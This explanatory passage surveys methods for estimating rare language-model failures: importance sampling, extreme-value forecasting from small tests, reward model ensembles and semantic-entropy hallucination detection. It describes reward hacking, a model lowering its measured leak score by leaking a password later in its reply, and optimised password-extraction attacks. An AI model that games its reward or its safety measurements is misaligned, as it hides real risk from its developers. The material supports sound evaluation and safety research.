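In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, while limiting how much the copy could differ from the original. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for such events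 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An earlier method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly cuts off an answer and writes a new ending. When Yang and colleagues tested it, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. If they split an answer that represents 1% of the total probability into ten copies, each copy represents 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average whichever answers they copy, but a poor choice makes it noisier.

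All these methods need a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. For harmful text, another language model usually makes that decision, and Angell and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10 million, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. False alarms then outnumber real failures by 1,000 to one, so even a perfect sampling method would estimate the rate of false alarms.

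### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risk across prompts from a test in which nothing has gone wrong yet. They measure r(x) for every test prompt, because a prompt with a failure chance of one in 10,000 gives more information than the bare fact that its answer was safe. They convert each chance into a score,

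ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to predict record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for the highest scores of many distributions. On that line, one prompt in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a, so −ln r(x) for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

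Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure chance of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. This tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 2/3, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 is 10^−2.67.

| Number of prompts | Failure chance of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 6.5% (forecast) |

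To test the rule, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, r(x) was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without repeated sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

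The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were better for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the worst probability was 0.05.

The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the extrapolation over that range. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

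Even when that assumption holds, a small test may contain none of the prompts that matter most. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to attacks. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

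Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A model could learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which had leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards. The method still needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it doesn't protect against kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

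Angell and colleagues had more success with a forecast of this type, but their test was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a deployment set. Each original request had 25 versions, so almost every original had versions in both sets.

The forecast can fail completely if the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two prompt distributions can be as similar as one likes by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. This is because a few prompts in a billion can determine the worst case while hardly affecting how similar the distributions are.

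### Reward models

Sometimes training itself causes the change in inputs. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, the reward model learned from a limited sample but has to score answers that keep changing during training. Because training favours any answer that the reward model scores too highly, the answers shift towards its mistakes rather than changing by accident. Exploiting these mistakes is called reward hacking.

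A reward model that is right on average can still overrate the answer it scores highest. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10,000 answers then has an expected score of about 5.4, half from quality and half from error. If developers average the scores of five reward models with independent errors, the winner's expected quality rises from 2.7 to 3.5, and its expected error falls from 2.7 to 0.7. If all five models make the same errors, averaging changes nothing.

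In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with cautious rules for combining scores, such as taking the lowest. These ensembles substantially reduced the exploitation of scoring errors, especially when some of the human judgements in the training data were wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that raising a language model's score on one reward model did not necessarily raise its score on another trained on the same data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and worked best when their members were pretrained with different random seeds, not just fine-tuned with different ones. But some reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar errors.

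Later work has reduced the computing resources ensembles need and looked for more useful differences between members. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), in one method the members share most of the network but each has its own final layer. Another method gives each member small adjustments throughout the network, and it worked better against reward hacking. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one also improved reliability on unfamiliar answers. But disagreement within an ensemble can shrink as its networks get larger, and it may not identify which answers people should check. In a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, choosing answers for human labelling by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

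### Disagreement in meaning

A single language model can also give conflicting answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The user samples several answers, and a second model groups those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 1.3 bits, which suggests that the model may be making things up. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the method state of the art but computationally demanding, and reduces the number of answers it needs by 41% on average. The method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), this happened for between 39% and 99% of the questions with made-up answers, depending on the dataset.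 Token probabilities gave some extra warning on six of the seven datasets but missed many of these cases. Rewording the question helps with some errors, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that others recur whatever the wording.
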